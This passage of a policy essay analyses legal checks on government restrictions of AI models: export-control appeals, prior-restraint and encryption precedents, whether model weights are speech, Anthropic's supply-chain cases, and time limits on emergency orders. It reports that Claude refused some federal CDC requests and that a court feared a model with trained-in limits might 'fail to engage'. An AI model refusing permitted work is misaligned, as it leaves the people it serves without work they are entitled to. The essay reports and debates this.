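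### Precaution and strict necessity

In their June letter, the security experts wanted restrictions only "to the minimal extent necessary to ensure the safety of the American public". Brooks (2025) sets out a stricter standard for open models in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. Governments would permit them by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce. The evidence would also have to reach a minimum level of confidence.

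Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, points out that many less burdensome measures don't involve changing or restricting the model. Security companies can repair flaws, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can control what they sell. He would also accept compulsory outside evaluation before release. But he wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, a claim that is hard to defend for hacking since Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 2026.

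A requirement for confident evidence can also be impossible to meet when the disaster is rare. Suppose delaying the publication of a model's weights by three months would cost $50 million in lost benefits. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. If the damage would be $100 billion, a reduction of more than 0.05 percentage points is enough. No current test can measure such a small difference, so a rule requiring confident proof would forbid the delay even when its expected benefit exceeded its cost.

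The same arithmetic could justify almost any restriction, because officials can always imagine a larger disaster. Environmental law has struggled with this problem under the precautionary principle. A common version of the principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A presentation published by EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, lists familiar complaints about this wording, including that it does not specify how serious a threat must be or what counts as irreversible or cost-effective. An EU version from 2000 requires at least a preliminary scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern.

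A law on AI models could combine precaution with strict necessity, because precaution concerns how much evidence officials need before they act, and necessity concerns which measure they choose. Officials could act on reasonable grounds for concern about a catastrophe, provided they explained how it might happen and had a test result or intelligence to support this. They would then have to use the mildest measure they could rely on to prevent the catastrophe.

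The burden of proof for whether a milder measure is reliable could depend on whether a mistake is reversible. In the cable television case, the government had to prove that the milder option would fail. That rule suits a hosted model, because the developer can repair a weak filter or withdraw the model later. Before an irreversible release, the law could instead require the developer to show that its safeguards would hold. A company that published its model's weights and relied on trained refusals for safety would rarely succeed, because users can remove the refusals. It might still be able to offer the same model through a monitored service.

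## Appeals, courts and freedom of speech

Officials and companies will sometimes restrict a model by mistake, and people who lose access need a way to get the decision reversed. They can ask the decision-maker to reconsider, appeal to a higher official, sue, or persuade legislators to intervene. Their chances of success depend mostly on who imposed the restriction and how long it lasts.

### Asking companies and officials to reconsider

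When a company refuses someone access, that person can usually only ask the company again. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech from the government, not from private companies. A security researcher whom Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing therefore had no free-speech claim against the company.

An excluded user may have a claim if officials caused the refusal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. Weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a suit over deleted social media posts because the plaintiffs could not link the deletions to official pressure. A company that was left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have the same difficulty, since OpenAI and the White House gave different accounts of who approved customers.

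Commerce Department rules generally let anyone directly harmed by an export-control decision appeal within 45 days to the under secretary in charge of export controls. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. An appeal can correct a junior official's mistake, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the under secretary in June, Jeffrey Kessler, reported to him. Anthropic got the order withdrawn through private talks that did not include its customers.

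### Why export-control orders are hard to contest

US courts normally review federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because officials ignored important evidence. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from this kind of review. A challenger has to argue instead that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress granted, so a badly reasoned order can still survive in court. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that claims that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeed.

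Orders are harder to challenge when they are secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to infer from press reports that the June order probably relied on the 2018 Act, because the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis. The department often uses private letters like this one to control chip exports to China, but those letters concern particular customers, while the June letter covered every foreign national.

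The only known lawsuit against the order came from Legion, the legal technology company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. It sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to OpenAI (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

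Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion made no free-speech claim (the news site SAN, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion had dropped the case by 7 July (Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

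Earlier challenges to national-security restrictions ended similarly. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban certain transactions with the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. WeChat users quickly persuaded a California judge to block the WeChat ban on free-speech grounds, which shows that customers can sometimes win. President Biden then revoked the orders, and the parties dropped the cases as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide (Thompson Hine). In an arms-export case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal as moot without deciding whether the Administrative Procedure Act applied. A judge can continue with a case if the government seems likely to repeat its conduct, but the challenger must keep paying lawyers after getting what it wanted.

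European developers have a clearer way to appeal. If they apply within two months, they can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding Commission decision, and they can also ask it to suspend the decision while the case continues.

Legislators usually intervene too late to help current users. S&P Global reported Kessler's testimony to a House committee on 17 July, more than two weeks after the order ended. Congress could pass a law to lift an order, but overriding a presidential veto would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

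### Prior restraint and film censorship

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before anyone publishes it. US courts are especially suspicious of such bans because the public never sees what it has lost. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But courts sometimes allow prior restraints. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information.

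Even when a government may screen material in advance, it has to follow a fair procedure. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without asking, and the state convicted him while conceding that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. The board could ban a film without going to court, which left the cinema to bring an appeal, and in the one reported case final vindication had taken six months. The Court required three safeguards:

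- The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief, with a fixed limit, and serve only to preserve the status quo.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court later gave customs officers 14 days to start a case over imported pictures they considered obscene, and judges 60 days to decide it.

The second safeguard would work differently for released and unreleased models. Before a company publishes a model's weights, a short ban preserves the status quo while a judge considers the evidence. Once a model is in public use, an order to withdraw it changes the status quo, so officials can rely less on that justification.

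### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. According to SAN, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. That November, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive export list. Bernstein challenged the new rules too and won again.

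In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The panel found that the export rules lacked the safeguards in *Freedman*. Some applications had no firm deadline for a decision, and rejected applicants could not get a court to review the outcome. Commerce's orders on AI models are now also exempt from ordinary court review. But the panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as expressive.

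The 1999 ruling is not a binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September to rehear the case before more judges. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final appeal ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that judges must also consider what the code does, and it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

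### Whether model weights are speech

People can read Bernstein's source code and learn how he thought encryption should work. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for machines. On this view, a ban on publishing weights is closer to a ban on selling a dangerous machine part than to a ban on a book. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that courts have repeatedly upheld limits on what source code does, and concludes that limits on weights, which express less, should also be upheld.

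An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it accepts that this is contestable. If they are pure speech, government restrictions on access to them would have to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means.

Model weights could be protected speech even though nobody can read them, since the law protects digital films and nobody can read the numbers in those either. A better reason to treat models differently is that a developer has not chosen most of a model's answers, whereas a director chose what the film shows. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues on similar grounds that a model's answers have no protected speaker. He would still protect tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, though less strongly than speech itself. A dissident who uses a model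 to write leaflets might therefore have a claim even if the model's developer doesn't.

The label matters most in borderline cases. A ban on weights that would let beginners make a pandemic virus could probably survive strict scrutiny, but a ban based on a small and uncertain increase in hacking probably could not.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. If such a system followed *Freedman*, the government would have a short, fixed time to object to a release, and would then have to go to court and prove the danger. These requirements would give the law a better chance of surviving if courts later decided that weights are speech, and would give developers some protection against officials who never answer even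 if courts decided otherwise.

Someone who regards weights as functional objects can reply that the state makes aircraft and drug manufacturers prove their products are safe, and need not treat AI developers better. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials did not judge what people would say. An agency that tests only a model's hacking skills could make the same argument.

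Deadlines and prompt court review are worth having even if weights are not speech, because the trouble they cause is small compared with the harm an unchecked licensing office can do. The burden of proof is harder to settle, because a court that wrongly allowed the release of weights could not recall them, and its mistake could lead to deaths, which wrongly allowing a film rarely does.

### Anthropic's supply-chain cases

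The main AI litigation of 2026 concerned a sanction against a developer. The sanction didn't take a model away from the public, but the case is the best evidence so far of how judges treat a claim that an AI company endangers national security.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to name the company a supply-chain risk if it didn't agree. As an alternative, he mentioned declaring it essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude. Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain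 risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before acting, and violated the supply-chain law. According to the order, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Lin noted that officials had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic while calling it a danger. They had also backed away from their claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military was using it, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than other AI models.

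On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could build its contract limits into Claude through training, so officials could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" when they needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found no retaliation, because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety limits.

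The two courts applied different laws, but they also judged similar facts differently. Claude had refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly worked to resolve the problem. The D.C. Circuit counted refused government tasks as evidence of risk even though Anthropic had since resolved the issues, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

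The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin saw no urgency that would justify acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the department had promptly explained the exclusion and let Anthropic contest it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's request, the majority also excused skipped steps because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If that summary is accurate, the reasoning is troubling, because a company would have the least protection when an official had already made up his mind.

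Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision was known by early December. Lin's permanent injunction remains in place, but defence contractors must still comply with the Washington designation (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026)).

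These cases don't settle whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein doubts that they generally are, but he filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer can have a strong claim that officials punished it for its opinions even if it has no right to publish its model.

### Time limits for emergency orders

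Lawsuits are slow, so some safeguards have to apply automatically. The Atlantic Council proposed that emergency orders require a written finding of harm and notice within 48 hours to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress. The orders would expire after 30 days without new evidence. These limits are modelled on sanctions and foreign-investment law. The Atlantic Council also wants published rules on how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal an order or have it narrowed.

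A finding written beforehand prevents officials from inventing their reasons later. The late memorandum in Anthropic's case shows that this is a real danger. Telling Congress involves people outside the administration, including its opponents. If a restriction expires automatically, officials have to act to continue it, whereas under the June order Anthropic had to persuade them to end it. But that order lasted only 18 days, so a 30-day limit alone would not have ended it sooner.

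An invented case shows how the safeguards would work together. On a Monday morning, a security company tells the Commerce Department that a bypass lets a hosted model attack ambulance dispatch software. Millions of people use the model, including a newspaper using it to search leaked government documents nine days before an election. The developer's chief executive criticised the president the previous week. In the table, the law is assumed to cover imminent harm as well as harm already under way, and to require a judge to hear the case within a week.

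| Day | What happens | Danger of delay | Danger of haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government testers reproduce the attack in 4 of 10 attempts; the Secretary signs a finding and takes the model offline that evening | Criminals can use the bypass all day | Nobody has checked whether other models can do the same, or whether blocking a few functions would be enough |
| 2 | The finding reaches Congress | Little, while the model is offline | Members see only the evidence that officials chose to include |
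| 7 | A judge hears officials, the developer and the newspaper | A judge who lifts the order too early restores the danger | The newspaper has lost a week and has two days left |
| 12 | The developer installs a new filter, which stops 50 test attacks out of 50, and asks officials to reconsider | A rarer bypass may still work | Users wait while officials check a repair that may already be sufficient |
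| 30 | The order expires unless officials have new evidence | An unrepaired model could return | Officials may present old evidence as new |

Whether the judge should hear the case before or after the shutdown depends on how likely an attack is during the wait for a hearing. Suppose the chance of an attack that would kill 20 people by delaying ambulances is 2% a day. Waiting a week would mean about a 13% chance of an attack, or 2.6 expected deaths, so officials should act first. If the daily chance were only 0.01%, the same wait would mean about 0.014 expected deaths, and the newspaper's claim to be heard first would be much stronger.

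The officials who want the order would also supply that estimate, and in this case they might want to stop the newspaper. The law could let them act at once but require them to start the court case themselves within two or three days, as *Freedman* required of censors. Anthropic's draft bill would go further by requiring a judge's approval before any suspension.

Fifty attacks have failed by day 12, which is encouraging, but the bypass could still work in up to about 6% of attempts. Officials could restore the model for most users and keep its coding functions offline while testing continues. The newspaper would get its search tool back, though too late for the election.

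The rule for day 30 needs a small change. If the developer never repaired the bypass, the original evidence would still hold, and requiring new evidence could put a dangerous model back online. Congress could instead require a fresh test of the current model and a comparison with other publicly available models. Officials could then renew the order if the danger remained, but not rely on a month-old result after the developer had fixed the problem or a rival had released an equally capable model.
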